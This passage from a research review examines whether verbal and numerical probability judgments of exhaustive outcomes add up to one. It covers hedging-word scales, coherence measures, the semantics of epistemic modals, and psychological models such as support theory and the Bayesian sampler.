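The last row shows the effect of letting "unlikely" start at zero. On the older IPCC scale and on NATO's, the probabilities of five "unlikely" outcomes total at least 0.5, which leaves too little for a "likely" one. On the current IPCC scale they can total zero, so a speaker can add any number of "unlikely" outcomes to a list without making it fail the test.

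These results apply only where writer and reader both follow the scale. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment with 1,202 people, readers' estimates agreed better with NATO's scale when a forecast gave the range in numbers than when it gave only the word. Adding the word to the numbers did not improve agreement further.

### What wide ranges hide

A set of hedging words passes if at least one coherent assignment of probabilities fits it, whether or not the speaker had such an assignment in mind. Suppose someone privately gives the three boiler causes probabilities of 0.85, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 1.45. On the current IPCC scale she can correctly call them "likely", "unlikely" and "unlikely", and her words pass.

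Wider ranges make incoherence harder to detect. If every word ran from 0 to 1, every set would pass. "Possible" is not far from that extreme, since the median person gives it a range more than 0.5 wide. The invented curve in the previous section gives "possible" a range of 0.15 to 0.60. A speaker using that range could call every outcome "possible" on any list of two to six outcomes and always pass, so passing would be almost no evidence that her judgments agree.

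Replacing each range with its midpoint makes the test stricter, but it also brings back the problems of the point reading. Mandel and Irwin note that the midpoint is the expected value of a range if the probabilities within it are distributed symmetrically. On the current IPCC scale, the midpoints for "likely, unlikely, unlikely" are 0.83, 0.165 and 0.165. They total 1.16, so the set fails the test even though it passes when the words are read as ranges.

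Membership curves offer a way between the two, because one can raise the threshold of fit, which narrows the ranges, until the set stops passing. Take the two invented curves again, and an answer with one "likely" and two uses of "possible". At threshold t, the lower bound is 0.5 + 0.2t for "likely" and 0.3t for "possible". The three lower bounds total

0.5 + 0.2t + 2 × 0.3t = 0.5 + 0.8t,

which is at most one as long as t is no more than 0.625. The upper bounds total at least 1.3 at every threshold, so they cause no trouble. The best coherent assignment is 0.625 for the "likely" outcome and 0.1875 for each of the others, and every word then fits to degree 0.625.

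An answer that calls each of three outcomes "possible" does much better on the same curves. With a probability of 1/3 for each outcome, every word fits to degree 0.94. The range test at a threshold of 0.5 passes both answers, but the best achievable fit is lower for the first. Calculating this fit requires measuring whole curves, and the result is only as good as those curves.

### A coherent speaker with few words

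A speaker whose probabilities are coherent can still fail the point test because she has too few words, so a failure does not prove that her judgments disagree. Suppose she has five words, worth 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and always chooses the one closest to the probability she has in mind. If she gives each of four outcomes a probability of 0.25, she will describe each with the word worth 0.2. Her words then total 0.8, although her probabilities total 1.

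The gaps between words limit how large this error can be. A probability that lies between two neighbouring words is never further from the nearer one than half the gap between them. Below the lowest word, the error is at most the distance from that word to 0, and above the highest, at most the distance to 1. If h is the largest error possible anywhere on the scale, then for n outcomes

|total of the words − 1| ≤ n × h.

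The widest gap in this vocabulary is between 0.2 and 0.5, so h is 0.15, and the total of four words can differ from 1 by at most 0.6. The true limit is tighter, because four probabilities that sum to 1 cannot all have the largest rounding error. Across all possible combinations, her four words total between 0.65 and 1.4. The low total comes from probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which round to 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05. Probabilities of 0.36, 0.36, 0.14 and 0.14 round to 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives the high total.

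Long lists make the problem worse. Ten equally likely outcomes have probability 0.1 each, which rounds to 0.05, so the rounded values total 0.5. Forty equally likely outcomes have probability 0.025 each, which also rounds to 0.05, so the rounded values total 2. A speaker with no word for probabilities below 0.05 cannot describe forty outcomes coherently, whatever she believes.

Petridis and colleagues account for a related problem in an experiment where they give a model a number, ask it for a matching phrase, and then ask what number the phrase represents. They point out that a model that only ever expresses a few distinct values cannot always return the original number, however consistent it is.

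The range test is a fair way to judge a speaker with a small vocabulary. It gives each word the range of probabilities that would round to it, rather than a single value. The word worth 0.2 covers 0.125 to 0.35, and four uses of it pass because their lower bounds total 0.5 and their upper bounds total 1.4, a range that includes 1. The word worth 0.5 covers 0.35 to 0.6, and three uses of it fail because their lower bounds already total 1.05. A coherent speaker who picks the nearest word from this vocabulary would never describe three exhaustive outcomes that way. The test assumes that the speaker does pick the nearest word, and it requires knowing which other words she might have used.

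### How large a failure is

The simplest measure of a failure is the total minus one, and its sign shows whether the probabilities are too high or too low. When the words stand for ranges, the equivalent is the distance from one to the nearest total the set allows. On the current IPCC scale, that distance is 0.32 for two "likely" outcomes and 0.01 for three "unlikely" ones.

This measure ignores the number of outcomes. Two outcomes at 0.6 each and ten at 0.12 each both total 1.2, but to reach 1, each of the two must fall by 0.1 and each of the ten by only 0.02. The measure also ignores judgments about events not on the list. In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model stated probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring ranges of a stock's return, but 0.8167 for the two ranges combined. Those three numbers would conflict even if the model's probabilities for a full list of separate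 ranges had totalled 1.

A second measure is the distance from the speaker's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) develops this idea for several kinds of distance. With squared distance, if n probabilities total S, the nearest coherent set comes from subtracting (S − 1)/n from each one, as long as this leaves none below zero. The squared distance is then (S − 1)²/n.

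Hess and Levine also consider a distance based on logarithms, known as binary KL divergence. For one outcome with given probability q and coherent probability p, it equals

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

and the total distance is the sum over all outcomes. The choice between the two can matter a good deal. Take probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.05, which total 1.15. By squared distance the nearest coherent set is 0.85, 0.15 and 0, which declares the third outcome impossible. By the logarithmic distance it is about 0.84, 0.13 and 0.03.

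Such distances matter because a speaker whose probabilities are incoherent is certain to lose accuracy, even if nobody bets against her. Hess and Levine recount a theorem by Predd and colleagues about scoring rules that reward honest forecasts. Each such rule has a matching distance, and the coherent set nearest to an incoherent one by that distance scores better whichever outcome occurs. Under the squared-error score, for example, replacing 0.9, 0.2 and 0.05 with 0.85, 0.15 and 0 lowers the penalty by 0.0075 in all three cases, which is exactly the squared distance between the two sets.

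The third measure is Andrews and Sarkar's guaranteed betting loss. If we make the probabilities coherent while keeping the largest change to any one of them as small as possible, that largest change equals the loss, as it did with the three boiler tickets. For an exhaustive set, the loss is |S − 1|/n, again as long as no probability would drop below zero.

| Probabilities | Total minus one | Squared distance | Logarithmic distance | Guaranteed loss |
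|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.0200 | 0.041 | 0.10 |
| Ten outcomes at 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.0040 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| 0.52 and 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.0008 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 and 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.0008 | 0.016 | 0.02 |

The guaranteed loss is the same for the last three sets because it depends only on the largest change, not on how many outcomes need one. But the last two sets contain different kinds of error. In one, an event and its negation each get 0.52, which is a slight error about a near coin toss. In the other, the event gets 0.99 and its negation 0.05, which implies both a 1% and a 5% chance that the event won't happen, a difference that would matter to an insurer. Only the logarithmic distance differs between these two sets, and it is about ten times as high for the set with 0.99 and 0.05.

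Andrews and Sarkar add that adding questions about the same outcomes can never lower the guaranteed loss and often raises it. Two models' losses are therefore comparable only if both answered the same questions.

All of these measures need numbers, so applying them to hedging words introduces rounding error. Andrews and Sarkar asked their models for four decimal places, so rounding could explain a guaranteed loss of at most 0.00005. For the five-word vocabulary, the limit is 0.15, or 3,000 times as large. A loss of 0.02 would be clear evidence of incoherence in their experiment, but a speaker with five words could show the same loss even if her underlying probabilities added up.

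## Readings of "likely", "probably" and "possible" that change the test

A coherent speaker can fail the sum test for reasons other than rounding. Some hedging words may have no fixed place on the probability scale. A speaker who calls all three boiler causes "possible" may mean only that she cannot rule any of them out, and then she has given no probabilities to add up. Linguists and philosophers have worked out what this and other readings would commit a speaker to. Psychologists have tested how people use the words, and in some cases numbers, but their experiments did not test language models.

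### "Possible" and "might" as not ruled out

*Epistemic Modals* (Yalcin, 2007) gives a precise version of this reading. It treats an information state as the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, that the information leaves open. "It might be the fan" requires the fan to be the cause in at least one world in the set, and "It must be the fan" requires it to be the cause in every one. If an engineer's information leaves all three boiler causes open, the engineer can say "might" of each, and could do the same for forty causes on a longer list.

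Some answers are still inconsistent on this reading. Once the information rules out the fan, no world with a broken fan remains in the set, so no information state fits "it isn't the fan, but it might be". For the same reason, a speaker can't consistently say that it must be the sensor and that it might be the fan. An answer that calls one cause certain and another possible is therefore inconsistent, even if neither word has been assigned a number.

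It is less clear whether "might" also requires a minimum probability. The linguist Daniel Lassiter has proposed that it does, but he treats "possibly" as meaning any probability above zero. If "might" required a probability above 0.1, it could apply to at most nine outcomes, because ten such probabilities would total more than one. With only three boiler causes, it could apply to all of them under any minimum below one third.

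### "Probably" as more likely than not

"Probably" is more restrictive. On a common analysis, "probably A" means that A is more likely than not-A. If likelihood is ordinary probability, A must have a probability above one half, so at most one outcome in an exhaustive set can be probable. If the three causes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, none of them is probable.

Kratzer (1991) gives the best-known non-numerical account of these words in *Modality*. As Marushak explains in *Probability Modals and Infinite Domains*, context supplies a standard of what is normal, and possible worlds rank higher the closer they come to it. A is at least as likely as B if, for every world where B happens, some world where A happens ranks at least as high.

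Suppose the information leaves open one world for each boiler cause, and a failed sensor is the most normal fault. The sensor world outranks the other two, so the sensor is more likely than not, and "probably the sensor" is true. The number of other causes makes no difference. With forty other faults, all less normal, the sensor would still be "probable", even if an engineer gave it a chance of one in ten. Two outcomes can never both be probable, and if the sensor and the pipe tied for most normal, neither would be.

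The account has a problem when all three causes are equally normal. The sensor world ranks as high as each of the other two, so the sensor comes out as likely as "the pipe or the fan". Each cause is then exactly as likely as not, and translating that as one half gives a total of 1.5. Yalcin and Lassiter objected that, by the same reasoning, a coin is as likely to land heads as to land heads or tails. Kratzer revised the ranking rule in 2012, but Lassiter showed that the problem remains for outcomes that exclude each other, as the outcomes in an exhaustive set always do.

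Yalcin and Lassiter proposed ranking outcomes by probability instead. Holliday and Icard (2013), in *Measure semantics and qualitative semantics for epistemic modals*, show that this validates every inference on a list of thirteen that speakers should accept, and none of three that they should reject. One of the thirteen is that if rain is at least as likely as high winds, and high winds are likely, then rain is likely. Researchers have since built a benchmark for language models from inferences with "probably".

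### Whether the words supply anything to add

The sum test works only if "likely" describes a quantity that can be added, as "heavy" does and "hot" does not. Two suitcases together weigh the sum of their weights, but pouring two hot drinks together does not add their temperatures. Lassiter argues in *Modality, Scale Structure, and Scalar Reasoning* that comparisons of likelihood follow the same logic as comparisons of weight, and that probability explains why.

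Holliday and Icard show that a condition weaker than probability validates the same thirteen inferences and none of the three bad ones. They require only that A is at least as likely as B exactly when the part of A outside B is at least as likely as the part of B outside A. For example, "Brazil or Qatar will win" is at least as likely as "the US or Qatar will win" exactly when a win for Brazil is at least as likely as a win for the US. Numbers that meet this condition need not add up.

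For example, if each boiler cause has a probability of 1/3, we can replace the probability of every event, including combined events such as "the pipe or the fan", with its square root. The order of the events stays the same, so every "more likely than" and every "probably" keeps its truth value. A certain event still has the value 1 and an impossible one 0. But each cause now has the value 0.58, and the three total 1.73. If we squared the probabilities instead, the three would total 0.33.

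Even if all of a speaker's comparisons are correct, they therefore don't determine what her words add up to. The sum depends on the table that translates words into numbers. Ordinary language offers some support for such a table, since people readily say "there is a 70% chance of rain", and Marushak notes that accounts without numbers have difficulty explaining such sentences.

Holliday and Icard also repair the ranking of worlds. In their version, A is at least as likely as B only if each B-world can be matched with a different A-world that ranks at least as high. One sensor world therefore cannot match both the pipe world and the fan world. Marushak objects that this rule breaks down when infinitely many worlds are open, for example when a speaker knows that the number of stars is finite but knows no upper limit for it. The objection does not apply to finitely many worlds, where the repaired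 rule supports "probably" without numbers.

### A threshold that moves with the list

Lassiter's earlier paper *Gradable epistemic modals, probability, and scale structure* places "possible", "probable", "likely" and "certain" on a single scale and identifies that scale with numerical probability. In the threshold account that grew out of this work and Yalcin's, an outcome is likely if its probability exceeds a threshold θ that depends on the context. So k outcomes of an exhaustive set can all be likely only if kθ is below one. A threshold of 0.5 allows at most one likely outcome, and a threshold of 0.3 allows at most three.

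In *Bayes nets and the dynamics of probabilistic language*, Lassiter considers what a listener who knows nothing about two teams learns from "Team A is likely to win". One possible model starts with a set of probability assignments and uses the sentence to filter them. With a threshold of 0.5, "A is likely" removes every assignment that gives A a probability of 0.5 or less, and "B is likely" then removes the rest. Calling both outcomes "likely" fails because no assignment remains, which is the range test from the previous section in another form.

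Lassiter rejects this model of a person's beliefs because someone whose set starts with every possible assignment would learn almost nothing from evidence. After 150 heads in 300 tosses, the set still contains assignments in which the chance of heads is close to 0 and others in which it is close to 1. Lassiter prefers a single probability model that also represents how uncertain the person is about the coin's bias.

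*Talking about probability* (2015) asks which threshold would make "probable" most useful for a list of n outcomes. The speaker can either call an outcome probable or say nothing. Silence leaves the listener with an average belief of 1/n, while "probable" raises it to

θ + (1 − θ)/n.

The speaker wants the listener's belief to be at least as high as her own, and she is penalized by the square of any shortfall. If every combination of probabilities is equally common, the best threshold for "probable" is about 0.63 with two outcomes, 0.47 with three, 0.37 with four and 0.31 with five. Up to two outcomes out of three, or three out of five, could then be "probable".

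To test the model, the researchers described a game show to 425 people. A draw from 100 balls decided the winner, and each ball named one of two to five candidates. When candidate A had 40 balls, more people accepted "the winner is probably candidate A" as the number of candidates rose. The model's predictions correlated with the answers at 0.94, compared with 0.88 for a simpler rule that sets the threshold at 1/n.

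However, the other candidates all had equal shares. When A had 40 balls, a single rival had 60, but four rivals had only 15 each. People may have lowered their threshold for "probably", or they may have used the word for whoever was ahead. These explanations would lead to different uses of "probably" in a close race, where several candidates could pass a low threshold but only one can be strictly ahead.

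### "Likely" as the typical outcome

Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *What is a "likely" amount?*, found that people use "likely" for outcomes with much lower probabilities than the published scales allow. Their six studies had 2,228 participants, most of whom saw a graph of the chances of various amounts, such as the cost of a road. In the first three studies, participants wrote down a "likely" range. In the other three, they judged ranges the researchers had chosen.

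In one study, 87.5% of the participants who judged the words called a cost between £100 million and £110 million "likely", although the graph showed only a 15% chance of it. The ranges at the two ends of the graph, below £80 million and above £130 million, had slightly higher chances (17% and 18%), but only about a quarter of these participants called either one "likely". No range had a chance above 50%, so all of them were "not likely" by the published scales, but nobody labelled them all that way.

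Seventy-two Norwegian psychology students judged three separate ranges from the same graph, which had chances of about 29%, 15% and 29%. Eighteen of them called all three "probable" (Norwegian uses the same word for "probable" and "likely"). If the word is translated as about 70%, as it usually is, each of these students' answers add up to 210%, although the three ranges covered only 73% of the graph.

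In another study, 369 people saw a graph of future sea levels or Covid-19 infection rates, split into low, middle and high ranges that together covered every outcome, and rated how far they agreed that each range was "likely". For some participants, the middle range had a 15% chance and the other two about 42% each. In both scenarios, average agreement was above the midpoint of the five-point scale for all three ranges, and highest for the middle one. The averages do not show how many people agreed with all three statements.

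The middle range was the least probable of the three, so "front-runner" does not quite describe this use of "likely". But the range contained the tallest bar on the graph, so people may have compared single bars rather than the ranges in the question. Teigen and colleagues think that people use "likely" for a typical value, one that represents the whole distribution. If so, ranking the outcomes by probability is not enough to determine which ones people can call "likely".

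They conclude that the published scales hold only for two-outcome questions, such as whether it will rain. For example, NATO's scale equates "even chance" with about 50%, but if three players have an even chance of winning, they can't have 50% each.

### "Possible" and "unlikely" at the extremes

Earlier experiments by Juanchich, Teigen and others found that people use "possible" and "unlikely" for less probable amounts than the standard numerical translations suggest. Participants saw a range of amounts and were asked which amount a given word described. For batteries that had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, they thought it most appropriate to call 3.5 hours "possible" and 4 hours, longer than any battery had lasted, "unlikely". The top of a range usually has a very low probability, and an amount outside it has a probability close to zero. Yet when the same people translated "possible"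 into a number, they gave figures as high as 50%.

This habit can push the total for a good forecast above one. Suppose a speaker says that a battery will likely last less than 3.5 hours, that 3.5 to 4 hours is possible, and that more than 4 hours is unlikely. Her probabilities might be 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. The usual values for these words, about 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, add up to 1.4 because they understate the first probability and greatly overstate the other two.

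### Incoherent beliefs and misleading words

Suppose five candidates have chances of 0.30, 0.28, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.12, and a commentator who uses "likely" for front-runners applies it to the first two. His probabilities sum to one, so his beliefs are coherent. But a reader who takes "likely" to mean 70% will badly overrate both candidates, whose combined chance is only 58%. The commentator could correct his wording by saying that two candidates lead with about 30% each. A commentator who really believed that each had a 70% chance would have to change his beliefs rather than his wording.

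The studies by Teigen and colleagues contain signs of both faults. In the clearest case of coherent beliefs described in misleading words, participants considered an exam with one question drawn from a bank of 100, of which 25 were about the UK and 20 about Russia. The graph showed these counts, and almost everyone in the study could read off a single count correctly, but 89% of those given this version called a question about the UK "likely", and 79% said the same of Russia. Participants who answered every comprehension question correctly used the word no differently from the rest. They evidently knew the chances were 25% and 20% and thought "likely" described them fairly.

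The road-cost study looks more like incoherent belief. A separate group estimated the chances of the same ranges in numbers, and put the £100–110 million range at 55% on average instead of 15%. Their average estimates for the low end, a wider middle range and the high end added up to 124%, even though these ranges did not overlap and had gaps between them. The first group's words match these inflated numbers quite well, so people may have said "likely" because they overestimated the chance rather than because the word means "typical" to them. In the study of sea levels and infections, only 26.3% of participants gave numbers that added up across the three ranges.

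Some of the high numbers may come from the way the researchers asked for them. In the first two studies, participants completed a sentence explaining what experts meant by "likely" costs, and a person can fill in 70% from the usual meaning of the word without looking at the graph. The road-cost study avoided this problem because its numerical group had not described the ranges in words first. Teigen and colleagues also suggest that asking for a number makes people treat each range as a yes-or-no question, and that several such answers can easily total more than 100%.

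The table lists what each reading rules out when there are three outcomes.

| Reading | Most outcomes that can carry the word | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| "Possible" or "might": not ruled out | Three | Calling one outcome certain and another possible |
| "Probably": more than one half | One | Two or three "probably" |
| "Probably": above a threshold of 0.47 | Two | Three "probably" |
| "Likely": ahead, or close to the lead | Three, if they are nearly tied | Calling an outcome "likely" but denying the word to a more probable one |
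| "Likely": typical of the distribution | Three | No set of words, on probability alone |
| "Likely": about 0.7 | One | Two or three "likely" |

Calling two of three outcomes "likely" is therefore an error on some readings and not on others, and the word alone doesn't show which reading the speaker meant. A follow-up question can often settle this without numbers. If someone has called two candidates likely to win, we can ask, for each one, whether that candidate is more likely to win than to lose. A speaker who meant "front-runner" in the five-way race will answer no both times. If she answers yes both times, her judgments conflict, whatever she means by "likely".

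## How people's judgments of exhaustive outcomes add up

Most research on whether people's judgments pass the sum test has used numbers. When people estimate the chances of two outcomes, their average answers usually total about 100%. With three or more, the total is usually higher. Psychologists disagree about whether the excess comes from how people weigh evidence or from random error. The few experiments with words also raise doubts about whether a total of 100% means that people's sense of certainty obeys the rule.

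### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built *Support Theory* on the observation that people give different probabilities to the same event when it has different descriptions. In their account, a person attaches a level of support, s, to each description, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. When the person judges A against its rival B, the probability is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

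With two outcomes, the formula guarantees complementarity. The judgments of A and B have the same denominator, so they total one whatever the levels of support.

With three outcomes, the rival is a group. Someone judging whether the sensor caused the boiler fault compares it with "not the sensor", which covers both the pipe and the fan. The theory assumes that such a group never gets more support than its members get separately, and generally gets less:

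s(not the sensor) ≤ s(pipe) + s(fan).

Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, explain that people evaluate the alternatives to a single outcome as one composite and so lose some of the evidence for the individual alternatives. Listing the alternatives can restore that evidence by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked or drawing attention to ones they had neglected.

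Suppose each of the three boiler causes has a support of 1. The two rivals of any cause would have a total support of 2 if the person considered them separately, but they get only 1.5 when she lumps them together. She therefore gives each cause a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4, and the three probabilities total 1.2. Although she treated the causes alike, the total exceeds 1 because she compared each one with an undervalued alternative.

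More generally, if n outcomes have equal support and a lumped group keeps a fraction w of its members' support, the total is

n / (1 + (n − 1)w).

With w at 0.75, as in the boiler example, the judged probabilities total 1.23 for four outcomes and 1.29 for ten. The total stays below 1/w, or 1.33, however many outcomes are listed.

### What people's numbers total

Tversky and Koehler tested the theory on 196 Stanford undergraduates. According to a passage quoted in the course notes *PO 4700*, each student wrote down the last digit of their telephone number and estimated the percentage of American married couples with exactly that many children. The three most accurate students would each win $10. The average estimates for zero to nine children totalled 199%, and the medians totalled 180%. The students knew that the digit came from their own telephone number, so they had no reason to take it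 as a hint that this family size was common. Overestimating rare cases could not explain the result either, because the estimates for zero to three children were each above 25% and together totalled 145%.

Experts show the same pattern. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 52 physicians at Tel Aviv University the case of a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each physician estimated the chance of one of four outcomes:

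| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this admission | 14% |
| Survives the admission but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

These averages fit the support formula if a lumped group of three outcomes has about 41% of its members' combined support. That is a large discount, given that the physicians knew their colleagues were evaluating other outcomes.

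Redelmeier and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that people exaggerate whatever outcome a question mentions. If so, totals for two outcomes should also exceed 100%. They gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half estimated the chance that the patient would survive his hospital stay, and the other half estimated the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%.

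Different people answered the different questions in these experiments, so no individual gave contradictory answers. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) had the same people judge every outcome. They told 115 Stanford students and staff that a college student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course the student had taken. Participants then estimated the chance of each major. The researchers told them that giving one major 35% meant giving the other three a combined 65%. They also scattered the four questions about each course among others and changed the student's first name each time, to avoid prompting people to make their answers add up. Only seven of the 115 had totals of 100% or less.

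The totals also depended on the evidence. They were higher when the student had taken statistics or Western civilization, which fit all four majors fairly well, than when the student had taken French literature or modern physics. Koehler and colleagues call this the enhancement effect. Under the rules of probability, evidence that makes one major more likely must make at least one of the others less likely. Support can rise for all four majors at once, because a statistics course can strengthen the case for each of them.

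A fixed discount cannot explain this effect, because doubling every level of support leaves the formula's answer unchanged. Koehler and colleagues proposed that people discount the alternatives more heavily when the outcome in question has strong support. Someone with a good reason to suspect the sensor spends less effort on what else might be wrong. Their discount factor is w = 1 − b × s(A), where b is a positive constant. With b at 0.25, three boiler causes with a support of 1 each give the earlier total of 1.2. If the support for each doubles to 2, the discount factor falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The lumped rivals then have a support of 2 instead of 4, each cause gets a probability of 0.5, and the total rises to 1.5.

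### Totals below one

In the original version of support theory, the probabilities people give two exhaustive outcomes must total exactly one, and separate judgments of more than two must total at least one. In 1999, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz found totals below one for difficult factual questions with two possible answers. Someone who knows almost nothing about the freezing points of two liquids has little reason to think that the first liquid's is higher, and just as little to think that the second's is. She may therefore give both statements a low probability, although one of them must be true.

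In an experiment by Craig McKenzie, which Windschitl describes, participants learned about two invented diseases, zimosis and puneria. One group learned which symptoms pointed to zimosis and which to puneria. Another group learned separately whether each symptom was a sign of zimosis and whether it was a sign of puneria. Everyone then judged how likely each disease was in patients who had exactly one of them. The first group's probabilities mostly totalled one. The second group's tended to total more than one when a patient's symptoms fitted both diseases and less than one when they fitted neither.

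Idson, Krantz and colleagues (2001), in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, also found two-outcome totals on both sides of one. They extended support theory to allow for people treating the outcome in the question differently from its rival. An invented formula shows how a single habit of this kind could produce both failures. Suppose a person counts only half the support for the rival, but adds a fixed 1 for general doubt:

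P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + 0.5 × s(B) + 1).

If both outcomes have a support of 1, each gets a probability of 0.4 and the total is 0.8. With a support of 2, each gets 0.5 and the total is 1. With a support of 4, each gets 0.57 and the total is 1.14. The doubt has more effect than the neglect of the rival outcome when evidence is weak, but less when it is strong.

People may also interpret a description differently depending on its place in the question. Lyle Brenner and Yuval Rottenstreich suggested that, in questions such as whether a random graduate of a university is a salesperson rather than a social worker, people apply a narrower definition to the occupation they are judging than to its rival. For example, if each occupation has a support of 0.8 when it is being judged and 1 when it is the rival, each gets a probability of 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, and the total is about 0.89.

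### Random error as a rival explanation

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people do follow the rules of probability but make random mistakes. In their model, a person remembers many past episodes, each with a mark showing whether event A happened. To estimate the probability of A, she counts the marks, but she misreads each one with probability d. If the true proportion is P, she correctly counts a share (1 − d) of the episodes with A and wrongly counts a share d of those without it. Her average estimate is therefore

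(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d.

The true probabilities of n exhaustive outcomes total one. Adding the n estimates gives

(1 − 2d) × 1 + nd = 1 + (n − 2)d.

The estimates for two outcomes therefore total 1 on average, and the estimates for three total 1 + d. For example, if the three boiler causes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and d is 0.1, the average estimates are 0.58, 0.26 and 0.26, which total 1.1.

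The errors don't cancel because they pull every estimate towards one half. If d were 0.5, each mark would be as random as a coin toss and every event would get an average estimate of 0.5, so the estimates would total 1 for two outcomes and 1.5 for three. A smaller d pulls the estimates only part of the way. With two outcomes, the pull raises the smaller probability by exactly as much as it lowers the larger one, so their total stays at 1.

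One advantage of this account is that the result for two outcomes follows from the errors themselves, whereas support theory builds it into the formula. Costello and Watts also derive a test in which the errors should cancel. For any two events A and B, the rules of probability require that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

Each of the four estimates contains the same added d. Two of the estimates are added and two are subtracted, so the d's cancel and the result should average zero even though the individual estimates are biased. In the experiments, the average was very close to zero. If people were using unrelated rules of thumb for the four questions, their biases would cancel only by luck.

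The study of family sizes is harder to explain with the model. A total of 199% for ten outcomes implies that 1 + 8d = 1.99, so d is about 0.12. With that value, the estimates for any four outcomes should total at most 1 + 2d, or about 1.25, but the students' estimates for zero to three children totalled 1.45. Even if the students remembered an unrepresentative set of families, the shares of any four sizes in that set could not total more than one, so the same limit would apply. Each average came from only about 20 students, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that uniform random error was not the only cause.

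The enhancement effect is another difficulty for the model. With four outcomes, the model predicts a total of 1 + 2d whatever course the student has taken, so it can produce the effect only if the error rate d is higher for statistics than for French literature. The rate might differ between questions, as Costello and Watts describe misread memories as only one of many possible sources of noise. But the model would still have to explain why evidence that fits every outcome produces more errors. It also cannot explain average totals below one for two outcomes, because its errors cancel exactly in that case.

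### The Bayesian sampler

The Bayesian sampler, a model that Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed in 2020, leads to the same totals without any misreading. A person imagines or recalls N cases and counts the number S in which the event happens. She doesn't report S/N, because a small sample is unreliable. If she has imagined only two boilers and neither had a broken fan, it would be rash to call a broken fan impossible. She instead moves her answer towards one half:

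estimate = (S + β) / (N + 2β),

where β sets the strength of the adjustment. On average S is N × P, so the average estimate is

(N × P + β) / (N + 2β).

This is the noise formula with d = β/(N + 2β), so the judged probabilities of n outcomes total 1 + (n − 2)β/(N + 2β). If β is 1 and the person considers two cases (N = 2), the probabilities of three outcomes total 1.25. With ten cases, they total 1.08.

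Both models give the same formula, so we cannot tell from a total such as 1.25 which one is right. They differ in the effect of more thought. Considering more cases brings the sampler's total closer to one. In the noise model, remembering more episodes makes the estimates less variable, but their average total remains 1 + (n − 2)d.

The sampler's adjustment is reasonable for a single yes-or-no question, but it gives each of the three boiler causes a starting chance of one half. If the person remembered there were three possible causes, she could start from one third and use (S + β)/(N + 3β), and her average estimates would total exactly one. The excess therefore comes from adjusting each estimate as if it answered a separate yes-or-no question.

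### Words that add up for two outcomes

The main experiment to compare words with numbers found little difference between them. In *Comparing the Calibration and Coherence of Numerical and Verbal Probability Judgments*, Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993) used the method described earlier, in which people choose their own vocabulary and assign numerical meanings to it. Budescu and Wallsten report that 21 people judged 600 statements about geography, demography and history, 300 of them true and 300 their false counterparts. One statement was that the Monroe Doctrine came before the founding of the Republican Party, and its counterpart reversed the order. Participants saw the two versions in separate sessions, and also gave their verbal and numerical answers in separate sessions.

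The researchers added three fixed phrases to each participant's own phrases and used membership curves to convert the words into numbers in two ways. They also compared three payoff conditions to see whether incentives affected one kind of answer more than the other.

Wallsten and colleagues found that judgments of complementary events were "essentially additive under all conditions", so the totals were close to one for words and numbers alike. Payoffs changed how people distributed their answers and how overconfident they were, but in the same way for words and numbers. The formats differed in that people were more overconfident in words and used 0.5 more often than its verbal counterpart, "toss-up". Budescu and Wallsten suggest that people with only a vague opinion may choose 0.5 because it is easy to defend whatever the answer turns out to be.

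The experiment shows that hedging words can pass a point test when each speaker supplies her own table of meanings. However, the researchers assessed the totals across all items rather than pair by pair, so a pair that totalled 0.8 could offset one that totalled 1.2. Under the noise account, we should expect average totals of one for two outcomes even from people who never think about the sum rule.

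Verbal probabilities are harder to add up across longer lists because their meanings change with the number of outcomes. In experiments by Tsao and Wallsten, which Budescu and Wallsten review, the probability that best fitted "even chance" was 0.50 when there were two outcomes and 0.25 when there were four. Phrases for high probabilities also became more suitable for lower ones. Four outcomes that each have an "even chance" therefore total 2 if the phrase is given its two-outcome value and 1 if it is given its four-outcome value.

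Karl Halvor Teigen found that people were just as ready to use phrases such as "great chances" when there were more alternatives, and concluded that they overestimate probabilities more as lists grow. Budescu and Wallsten think it more likely that people judge "great" relative to an equal share, 1/n, so that the phrase means a lower probability on a longer list. A numerical probability means the same thing however long the list is, which is one reason why the evidence for totals above one is stronger for numbers than for words.

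Listeners may not adjust the meanings as speakers do. In another of Tsao and Wallsten's experiments, one person described the chances of events in words and numbers, and another used the descriptions to estimate how often the events would happen. The estimates were equally accurate in both formats when there were two outcomes, but less accurate with words than with numbers when there were four.

### Certainty that rises for both outcomes

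Windschitl designed his experiments to find failures that averages across factual questions could hide. He gave 440 students four short scenarios and asked how certain they were of each possible outcome. In one scenario, two politicians were the only candidates left for an award. Half the students read a version in which both candidates looked strong, and the other half read one in which neither seemed to fit. Students chose their answers from either 11 percentages or 11 phrases running from "impossible" to "certain". Windschitl scored each answer from 0 to 10 and added the scores for all the outcomes in a scenario.

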